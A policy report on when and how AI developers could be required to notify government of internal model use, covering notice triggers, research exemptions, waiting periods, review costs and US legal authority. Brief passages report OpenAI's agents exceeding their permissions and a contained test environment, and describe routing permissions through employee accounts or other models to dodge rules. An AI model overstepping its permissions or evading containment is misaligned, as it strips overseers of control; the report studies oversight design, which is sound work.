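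Even where a law mentions internal use, its scope can be unclear. California and New York both expect a developer to review the risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. It could refer to hours of use, number of users or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill has a bigger gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights for government evaluation on request, and would ban a developer that didn't comply from deploying its model. But it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company, so the ban wouldn't affect a company that kept its model in-house.

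Kwon and Casper illustrate the assessment problem with a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, but if the company regards each change as minor, it need not disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. The company can also copy one assessed model into several versions that then develop separately.

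Dependence on company information makes both problems worse, because only the company knows how much it uses a model or how much the model has changed. A notice rule mainly addresses this dependence. It would do little about changing systems if companies had to give notice only once per model.

### Computing used in training

A plan to train a large model is the earliest event that could trigger a notice. The company knows about it months ahead, and a cloud provider, chip supplier or electricity company may see signs of it. The repealed 2023 federal order used this trigger. But a notice at this stage can't include test results, because there is no model to test.

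A developer could also get a very capable model without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of older ones, enlarge a model the company already has, or give the finished model more computing power when it runs. The paper finds that no existing threshold counts the computing used for inference, which means running a trained model. The EU's code of practice mentions a rise in inference computing as a reason to update a safety report, but only for models it already covers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in the original training.

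A developer could also avoid the threshold by spreading training across many small sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Better methods for training across distant sites would undermine the first condition, and more efficient training undermines the second.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, along with many harmless ones, and there is little agreement on where to put it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference. One proposal also has a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run. Under a rule with that limit, a company that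 retrained a model every week with 2 × 10²² calculations would reach the limit in the fifth week if the rule added the runs together, and never if it counted each run separately.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other counting problems. A company may use a lot of computing to generate artificial training data, or may have to restart a failed run, and a rule has to specify whether either counts. A harder case arises when a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a new model below the threshold. It is unclear whether the rule should cover the new model. Post-training once took about 1% of the total computing, but by 2025 observers estimated that it took 10% to 20% for some models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses computing in the initial run as its example of a measure that became less useful as the technology changed.

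The start of training has a firmer date than a plan does, and a jump in a site's power use could help confirm it. The end of training is a poor trigger because staff may have used early versions for weeks by then, and a company that keeps retraining a model could say that training hasn't ended.

### A dangerous test result

A test result is a much closer measure of the danger. A rule could require notice when tests show that a model can, for example, break into well-defended computers without help. At first only the company and any outside evaluators would know the result. A company could avoid the duty by testing badly or not at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would discourage developers from investigating their own models, which would be a serious harm because the public currently depends on those investigations.

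The result may also come late. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes companies' own thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's is for a model that could take over all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at roughly the same cost. A model that reached this threshold would probably have been doing much of a team's work for some time.

A list of dangerous capabilities would have the same weakness as the list of pathogens, since officials can list only the dangers they have thought of. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Trump administration reportedly planned to screen models before release, mainly for hacking ability. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the president asking officials to add chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and suggested five more areas, including automated AI research. The government had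 started with the danger that had just appeared, much as Congress began to regulate possession of anthrax after someone mailed it to senators.

Testing models individually can also miss dangers that come from combining them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with one model that works very well by itself but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but the two together could be dangerous.

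### First use and new permissions

The first use of a model by staff is closer to what worries METR, and it could be confirmed through employees or access logs. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests, before deploying the model internally. A company could send that document to the government as its notice.

Researchers try out a model while it is still in training, so its first use is hard to distinguish from a test. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can move gradually from experiment to daily work without a clear moment of deployment. A company could call the first few months "testing". A rule could instead require notice once in-house use of a model has consumed a fixed amount of computing. They think this would be harder to game, but it may not track the danger very well, because an employee who needs only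 a little computing to plan a cyberattack would stay far below the limit.

A rule could instead require notice when a company first uses a new model for automated AI research, which many people consider the most dangerous in-house use. Kwon and Casper say that triggers based on what a system does target the right thing but depend on reports that officials can't easily check. The rule would also have to define automated research. Companies already use AI to write most of their code, and Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that the figure there was about 90%. If writing code for AI experiments counts, nearly every new model does automated research on its first day, and this trigger is no different from one based on first use of any kind. If it doesn't count, the rule must say how much of a project the model has to do by itself.

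New permissions are easier to date. A model can't edit the company's training code or launch a training run until somebody gives it an account or a key, which normally leaves a record. Granting that access is a deliberate decision, so a rule could require the company to give notice first. Under the EU code, access to additional tools can already be a reason to update a safety report.

A company could get around a permissions rule by letting a model work through an employee's account, or by giving the new permission to another model that passes instructions along. A broad rule would also produce far too many notices, since engineers connect models to tools all the time. The rule would need to cover only a few permissions, such as changing training code, starting large training runs, altering security controls and switching off monitoring.

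Even a good permissions rule would miss some dangers. An insider who only wants advice on an attack doesn't need to give the model any new access, and neither does a thief who copies the weights. A model could also exceed its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### One model, month by month

In this invented example, a company trains a model at a steady pace, lets staff use an early version, and keeps changing it afterwards. For the lead times, the first dangerous act counts as happening on 17 May, when the model starts running experiments with the power to edit training code.

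| Date in 2027 | What happens | Trigger | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | The company approves a plan to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations | Planned computing | 133 days |
| 1 March | Training starts | Start of training | 77 days |
| 10 April | Training passes 10²⁶ calculations | Computing already used | 37 days |
| 20 April | Staff start writing code with an early version | First use by staff | 27 days |
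| 10 May | The company lets the model edit its training code | New permissions | 7 days |
| 17 May | The model starts running experiments to improve its successor | First use in automated research | 0 days |
| 30 June | Training ends | End of training | −44 days |
| 14 July | A test finds a dangerous ability that is on the official list | Test result | −58 days |
| August | The company retrains the model every week on its own code | None | None |
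| 1 September | The company connects the model to two others, one of them good at finding software flaws | New permissions, if the rule covers connections | −107 days |

The table gives the date of each event, but a rule could require notice before the event. If the company had to report new permissions thirty days ahead, its notice would be due on 10 April and the lead time would be 37 days. No rule could require notice thirty days before a test result, because the company doesn't know what the result will be.

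The two parties might also disagree about 20 April, when staff used the model to write experimental code. A regulator could argue that the model was already doing AI research, and the company could reply that it was only helping staff type faster.

The later changes are the hardest to cover. If the danger came from combining three models in September, the January notice came 240 days earlier but described a model that nobody had yet built. The weekly retraining in August wouldn't trigger a notice unless the rule added the runs together or required the company to retest the model. One notice per model is therefore not enough, and an AI rule would need something like the protocol amendments that drug sponsors file when they change a trial.

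### Research exemptions for chemicals and pesticides

Any trigger based on use also needs a rule on research, because companies could describe almost everything they do with an in-house model as research. Chemical regulation has handled this problem for decades. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical, according to EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). The agency therefore doesn't have to wait for a sale to learn of the substance.

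EPA's regulation *Exemption for research and development* (2024) lifts that duty for a company that makes a chemical only in small quantities and solely for research. A quantity is small if it is no greater than the research reasonably needs, and there is no weight limit. A technically qualified person must use the chemical or supervise its use. The company must warn the people who handle the chemical about any health risk it has reason to suspect. If all the work stays in a laboratory that handles the chemical with the care used for chemicals of unknown toxicity, the company doesn't have to review health data on the chemical.

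Companies don't have to apply for this exemption. But if the EPA asks, a company must prove that it qualifies, as the agency's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* explains. Research can include work to develop a product, and the company may charge for a chemical that its customer uses in research. But it can't supply consumers, and it loses the exemption if it uses any amount for another commercial purpose.

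An AI rule with the same exemption would not cover automated AI research. A company could use a model for years to design better models, and would have to tell the government only when it used the model for something else, such as trading on financial markets. The exemption makes sense for chemicals because researchers study the substance in a flask, whereas in automated AI research the dangerous model does the research itself.

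Test marketing, in which a company tries a new chemical with a few customers, falls between research and full production. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the company must apply to the EPA, which has 45 days to approve or refuse and can impose restrictions. J. J. Keller's *Exemptions for test marketing* shows that the applicant must give the maximum number of people exposed and explain how the test differs from both research and full commercial production. The nearest AI equivalent is a limited preview, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners.

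A company usually needs an experimental use permit to run large field trials of a new pesticide that it can't yet sell, and the EPA must decide on an application within 120 days. The agency presumes that laboratory work and trials on at most ten acres of land, or one acre of water, for each pest don't need a permit.

Some genetically engineered microbes are an exception. Anyone who wants to test one outdoors must notify the EPA first, however small the plot, because a microbe can multiply and spread beyond it. A model that can copy files and act over the internet is more like the microbe than the chemical, so the size of an experiment is a poor guide to its danger. Good containment would be a better reason for an exemption, but officials would have to check it, since OpenAI's agents were also in a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

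### Europe's line between science and products

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the developer puts it into service or on the market. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

Pistillo thinks neither exemption covers most in-house use. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A model that the company builds into such a system then counts as being on the market. On this reading, Article 2(8) stops applying once the company starts using the system, and Article 2(6) doesn't cover a model that also does other work, because research isn't its sole purpose.

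It is less clear what counts as scientific research. The Act treats it separately from "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which counts research as scientific only if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop products or improve production falls into another category. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, but using a model to improve the company's next product would not.

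Pistillo admits that both parts of this test are open to dispute. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. The EU's data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company could argue for a wider exemption. Because the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", putting a general-purpose model inside a system built only for science creates another loophole.

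The European Commission may clarify some of this. Its *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. Guidance on those subjects might not settle how the exemptions apply to an AI company's own research.

A notice rule could use the distinction between the two articles without the rest of the Act, exempting research that people do on a model and covering research that the model does. That is a reasonable limit on the research exemption, and it fits the invented example, in which the model starts running experiments on 17 May. But the rule would exempt OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test, which was research on a model, and would not address METR's worry about training. Some cases would also fit both categories, for instance when a model generates and grades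 the data for its own further training.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating the developer. They suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes lower thresholds of $100 million spent on computing for training in the past twelve months or $500 million in annual revenue from AI.

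One reason for this approach is that companies change more slowly than models. Officials can find out roughly what a company spends without deciding whether a retrained model is a new one. Small firms stay outside the rules, which also saves officials' time. A rule for companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as those created by combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a mistake in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

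A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think this would work for long, because courts and bank regulators can treat connected firms as one, and few companies could plausibly claim to be at the frontier. Americans for Responsible Innovation would count affiliates together to prevent such splitting.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. Drug and pathogen rules don't have this gap, because a single doctor with one patient must file an IND, and a small laboratory with one vial must register.

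Regulating companies above a spending threshold settles who must report, much as New York's register does, but not when they must give notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest disclosures at regular intervals, plus an extra one when a company makes a major decision that is likely to increase its systems' abilities substantially or create a serious risk. The company wouldn't have to decide whether it had built a new model, but it would have to judge which decisions were major, and officials would find that judgement as hard to check as they do "extensive" use.

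A law could combine the two approaches by using spending to choose the companies and then requiring each of them to report specific events, such as a planned training run or a model's first permission to edit training code. The duty to report that permission would apply to every model the company uses, including small ones below any computing threshold. The law still wouldn't cover a small company that fine-tuned somebody else's model and gave it the same permission.

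## How long could a review of an AI model take, and what would the wait cost?

A thirty-day review could fit between one AI model and the next, but a ninety-day review would still be under way when the next model was ready. Either would probably delay AI progress by less than its full length, because a company could continue its research with the previous model. The harder problem is how much reviewers could learn about a model in that time.

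### How fast do new models arrive?

In the invented drug calendar, the FDA's thirty-day wait took up less than 2% of the almost five years between the first compound and the first dose. AI models arrive much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, 41 days after Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind's release on 18 November was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These dates are only a rough guide, since a company may have a model in-house for weeks before release and many releases are small updates. The calculations below assume one substantially better model every two months.

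Progress may also be speeding up. METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and counting every developer's models gave 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

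Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers go faster.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of the production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was partly crediting AI's role in building its successors for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI巨头同日表态* (2026). The two accounts may describe different periods or measures, and neither company has made enough evidence public to settle the question.

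If METR's central estimate is right, a thirty-day review of an Anthropic model now delays as much progress as a sixty-day review would have before October 2025. Under METR's wider range, the equivalent is 39 to 90 days. A review period that suits one company may therefore be too long or too short for another, or for the same company a year later.

### Thirty and ninety days against a two-month cycle

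Suppose a company finishes training a better model every sixty days and can't use each model in-house until its review ends. Until then, staff use the newest model that has cleared review.

| | No review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average age of the newest model staff may use | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| How far it lags behind the newest model trained | Not at all | One model behind, half the time | One model behind half the time, two behind the other half |
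| Reviews open at once, on average, across ten such companies | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| New models a year, if each had to wait for the last review to end | 6 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

The last row shows the worst case, which applies only if a company can't start work on the next model until it has permission to use the current one. A notice rule wouldn't require that. If the work overlaps, the company still finishes six models a year, but it builds each one with help from a slightly older model.

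Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier companies in the US. If each filed for a new model every two months, there would be 30 to 60 filings a year, a tiny fraction of what the FDA's drug centre receives. But an AI filing would be much harder to judge, and the number of filings would rise sharply if the rule treated every partly trained version as a new model.

### The waiting period that Amodei proposes

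Amodei's November proposal is narrower than a review of every model. It would bar a model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future frontier models for a fixed period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The company could still test the model, and its staff could use it for work unrelated to building better AI. Lifland's detailed reply quotes the passage in full.

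Amodei wants the rule to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, which build theirs, without people intervening or understanding. He doesn't think AI can do this yet. Companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips, and he considers that mundane. With a waiting period, regulators don't have to decide exactly where harmless help ends, because a new model can't be used for any of this work until the period is over.

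As a voluntary experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably the model pursues the goals its developer intends. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

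The same remark explains why Anthropic wants the longer wait required by law. A company three months ahead that waited ninety days alone could lose most of its lead. If every US company waited, they would stay in roughly the same order, though foreign competitors would gain.

Unlike an IND review, a waiting period could pass without anybody reading a file. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a version closer to the drug rule. A developer would start the clock by sending an auditor a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact weights. For the next ten days, and perhaps eventually ninety, the developer could use that version of the model only for safety testing.

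Under the design, a model would become covered as soon as any version of it was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. The developer could keep training during the wait. Annawang rejected banning this because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and because research ideas would pile up during the delay and speed up progress later.

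### Why sixty days of waiting might buy 126

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the proposed waiting period to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that predicts when AI will reach particular abilities. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

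The delay is fairly short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In an invented example, a new model would make research 20% faster but must wait sixty days for review. During the wait, the company does sixty days' worth of work with the old model instead of 72. It can make up the missing work in ten days once the new model is available, so the review delays research by ten days rather than sixty. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the delay would be thirty days. The total delay grows because each better model has to wait too.

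Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, did a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). To be generous to Amodei, he assumed that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point of no return, and that nothing useful would happen during each 14-day wait. The waits would then add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure for 14-day waits.

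The AI Futures Project's own results are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of about two months to full automation of AI research, and of 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These results aren't independent confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly better models, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait. The forecasting model also assumes that computing power grows about 180% a year whatever happens to research. If a slowdown made investors more cautious, the delay would be longer.

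Other assumptions matter even more. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a research result will be valuable in the real world, a skill that is hard to train because nobody can score it quickly. The variant predicted AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027 with the original assumption and in February 2029 with the slower one. Changing this one disputed assumption shifted the forecast by twenty months, about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to the waiting period. It's not obvious whether the slower assumption would raise or lower their 126-day estimate. New models would speed up research less, so each wait would cause less delay, but there would be more time for waits to accumulate.

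Amodei has argued that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained a year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time. The 126 days do seem too few for that, although a sixty-day wait could still give useful time for a review.

### People who want a longer halt, and David Sacks

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates an international slowdown. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He also thinks Anthropic's six-week training delay did little by itself. His modelling gives a median effect of two or three days, which he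 suspects is a slight underestimate.

In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the AI Futures Project's published proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. One of the proposal's ideas for the US industry is a nine-month version of Amodei's wait, in which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. With a new model every two months, researchers would be using AI four or five models behind the newest.

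Others see more urgency. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and thinks that aggressive pacing or a pause may be necessary within the same six to twelve months. If they are right, a notice rule that took Congress two years to pass would come too late, even with a well-chosen waiting period.

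David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually by making life harder for smaller rivals (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). In September he had argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

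The charge of regulatory capture seems stronger against the audits and embedded evaluators, which a rich company can more easily afford, than against the waiting period. The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly hold back whichever company was ahead. A smaller company catching up might not have to wait at all, depending on how Congress defined the comparison.

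Sacks is also right that companies can slow down by themselves. Häggström makes the same point, although he fears AI and Sacks thinks such fears are overblown. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's 14 days fall well short of that, but they at least show that a company can start slowing down without a law.

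### What the drug lag shows

A delay also postpones benefits. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that researchers cured just a few years later. Economists and doctors argued about the same kind of loss in the debate over the "drug lag", the claim that Americans got fewer new medicines than Europeans, and got them later, after Congress tightened drug law in 1962.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain over the following decade and found that British patients usually got new drugs first. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the American figures in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs had fallen from around forty a year before the law to around sixteen a year after it. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate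 how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and he attributed essentially the whole drop to the law.

Some disputed this. The decline had begun before 1962, and companies may have used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more cautious, and they might have stayed cautious without a new law. Defenders of the FDA added that many of the missing drugs were close copies of existing ones or ineffective drugs that the law was meant to keep off the market.

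In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the US figure would have fallen threefold anyway, as Britain's did, US regulation roughly halved the productivity of drug research. But Britain is an imperfect control, because it had set up its own drug safety committee after thalidomide.

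We can learn little from these studies about the cost of a thirty-day notice. The IND was introduced at about the same time as the requirement to prove that drugs work and the end of automatic approval for sale, so the researchers couldn't easily separate their effects. The requirement to prove effectiveness is the most likely cause of most of the extra cost, because meeting it takes years of large trials.

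The FDA's experience in the 1990s is more useful. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The typical time to approve a new drug fell from around two years to around one, and companies increasingly launched drugs in the United States first. Much of the earlier delay had come from a shortage of reviewers.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

The select agent rules allow a more direct measurement, because they apply to research itself. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2010) examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the 2002 law. It counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between organisations. The control was *Klebsiella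 pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and isn't a select agent.

After 2002, more people published more papers on both agents, and more organisations worked together. The team had expected research to concentrate in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens, but it didn't. However, authors left the field at a higher rate than before, which wasn't true of the *Klebsiella* researchers, and each paper cost about two to five times as much in US research funding.

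The rules probably account for some of that increase, since guards, records and background checks cost money, but it's hard to say how much. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and some of the money went on new laboratories, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers at first. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase in funding, so using it as a control can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the spending. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the 2002 law from that of the previous year's PATRIOT Act, which restricted who could handle these agents. Counting papers also leaves out any thefts or accidents the rules prevented.

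An AI notice rule that required only a filing and a short wait would cost less than this. If it also required the security that Tier 1 laboratories need, the two- to fivefold figure would be a more relevant warning, although leading AI companies already spend heavily on protecting their weights.

### What could a reviewer learn in thirty days?

Drug reviewers can work quickly because sponsors all run much the same tests and use an accepted method to get from the results to a safe first dose. The FDA's 2005 guidance on starting doses sets out the usual method. The sponsor finds the highest dose that causes no significant harm in each animal species, converts each dose to a human equivalent based on body size, takes the lowest result and divides it by at least ten.

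For example, suppose rats tolerate 62 milligrams per kilogram and dogs tolerate 9. The standard conversion divides the rat figure by 6.2 and the dog figure by 1.8 to get human equivalents of 10 and 5. The reviewer divides the lower figure by ten to get a starting dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. A reviewer who sees a proposed first dose of 300 milligrams knows immediately that something is wrong.

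The method can fail. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after a first dose of an antibody called TGN1412, though the dose was about 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. All six survived. The small first trial limited the harm to the six people who received the drug, but harm from an AI model with access to a company's training systems may not be limited in this way.

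AI evaluation has no equivalent of the division by ten. A test can show that a model breaks into a certain kind of computer, but no accepted formula turns that result into a safe number of copies to run or a safe set of permissions. A model's behaviour may also change with the tools it has and the other models it works with. Annawang expects problems with swarms of models, long tasks and memory to be harder to find in short tests, and so suggests lengthening the wait over time. In 2026, OpenAI took at least seven weeks to notice what its own agents were doing, so a thirty-day test might easily have missed it.

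Even experts with unusual access disagree. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, while Anthropic had judged otherwise. METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be read in several ways.

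The time METR took is another warning about short review deadlines. Its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 12 August to 29 October, about eleven weeks, and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews and a great deal of internal data. That is roughly 27 person-weeks. To finish in thirty days, METR would have needed six or seven people and work that they could divide neatly. If each of 60 filings a year took the same effort, an agency would need about 35 reviewers. METR was studying a company's rate of progress, and a review of one model might take more work or less, but the rough figure suggests that the number of reviewers isn't an insuperable obstacle, though hiring them may be.

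A reviewer could learn other things within thirty days, including whether the company had tested the model at all, which systems the model could change, who could switch it off, and whether anyone would notice if it got out. If the answers were missing, an AI agency could object on that ground alone, as the FDA can, long before it could prove the model unsafe.

### What should silence mean?

Suppose an agency can review 20 models a year and receives 60 filings. If developers may proceed when the agency doesn't respond, 40 models go into use unreviewed. If they must wait for approval, those 40 are still waiting at the end of the year. At that rate the last one will wait two more years, and its developer could have trained a dozen better models by then.

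The shortage in this example might last. Drug approvals sped up only after Congress let the FDA charge fees, thirty years after the 1962 law. Select agent registration has taken some laboratories years, though few people notice because so few new laboratories apply.

OpenAI's founders have proposed something closer to a rule that treats silence as refusal. They would limit how far AI can surpass people and make companies prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the Axios column. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows more about its model than any official. But somebody must decide whether the proof is good enough, and Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, because he trusts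 companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. To slow AI down, he prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anybody to prove that a model is safe.

Treating a reviewer's silence as permission is probably the better default for most in-house models. Reviewers can't yet say what would justify approval, so requiring it would either stop almost everything or become a formality. A developer can also hide an in-house model much more easily than a drug company can hide a trial, and it has a strong reason to do so if it might wait two years for an answer. It has much less reason if the wait is limited to thirty days.

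There is a good case for requiring explicit permission before a few steps that would be hard to reverse, such as letting a model train its successor without people checking the work. Few companies would be ready to ask for that at any one time, so the queue would be short. The drug rules already mix the two defaults. Most trials can start if the FDA doesn't object, but emergency research and restarting a trial on hold need its explicit permission.

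Amodei's version falls in between, since the wait ends automatically unless the agency extends it. The power to extend would keep a short-staffed agency from having to let models through without adequate review, but an agency with no deadline of its own could keep extending the wait until it amounted to a refusal. Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide in much the same way, and she was right to, but a company with a harmless model would want some way to appeal.

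## Could US law require notice of private AI research, or make it secret?

Congress could probably require AI developers to give the government confidential notice of in-house research, especially if it asked for facts and not opinions. Making AI research secret from the moment somebody does it would be much harder, because courts almost never let the government block speech in advance. No existing statute clearly does either, though a few would let officials ask companies questions.

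### Which existing laws reach AI?

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues ranked laws by how likely officials were to use them to track or license advanced AI. They declined to predict whether those uses would survive in court, and concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation. The last column here applies their list to a model that a company uses only in-house.

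| Law | What officials could do | Likelihood of use (2024) | Would it reveal an in-house model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from companies | Already in use, reasonably likely to be used further | Yes, if officials ask about such models |
| Export controls | Require a licence to share technology with foreigners | Already in use, likely to be used further | Perhaps, if foreign staff use a controlled model |
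| Federal Trade Commission Act | Compel answers for a study of an industry | May be used for tracking | Yes, but only when there is a study |
| Atomic Energy Act | Require a permit for access to nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely | Only if the model can produce such data |
| Select agent law | Set security measures to keep listed pathogens from criminals | Unlikely | Probably not |

The two laws that resemble this report's precedents ranked near the bottom. To use the Atomic Energy Act, the Department of Energy would have to declare that models failing certain safety tests can probably produce Restricted Data, and then require permits for them. Developers could challenge the permit requirement as a restriction on speech. The department might also struggle to prove in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the United States or help another country.

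The select agent law requires the health department to set "safeguard and security measures" that keep pathogens from terrorists. To apply the law to AI, the department would have to interpret that phrase as covering models that could help someone make a pathogen. Bullock and colleagues doubt that the department has the staff or expertise to oversee AI in general.

Such creative readings have become harder to defend. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of great economic or political importance. In June 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing agency could license frontier models or classify AI research. A phrase about securing pathogens seems a particularly weak basis for either power.

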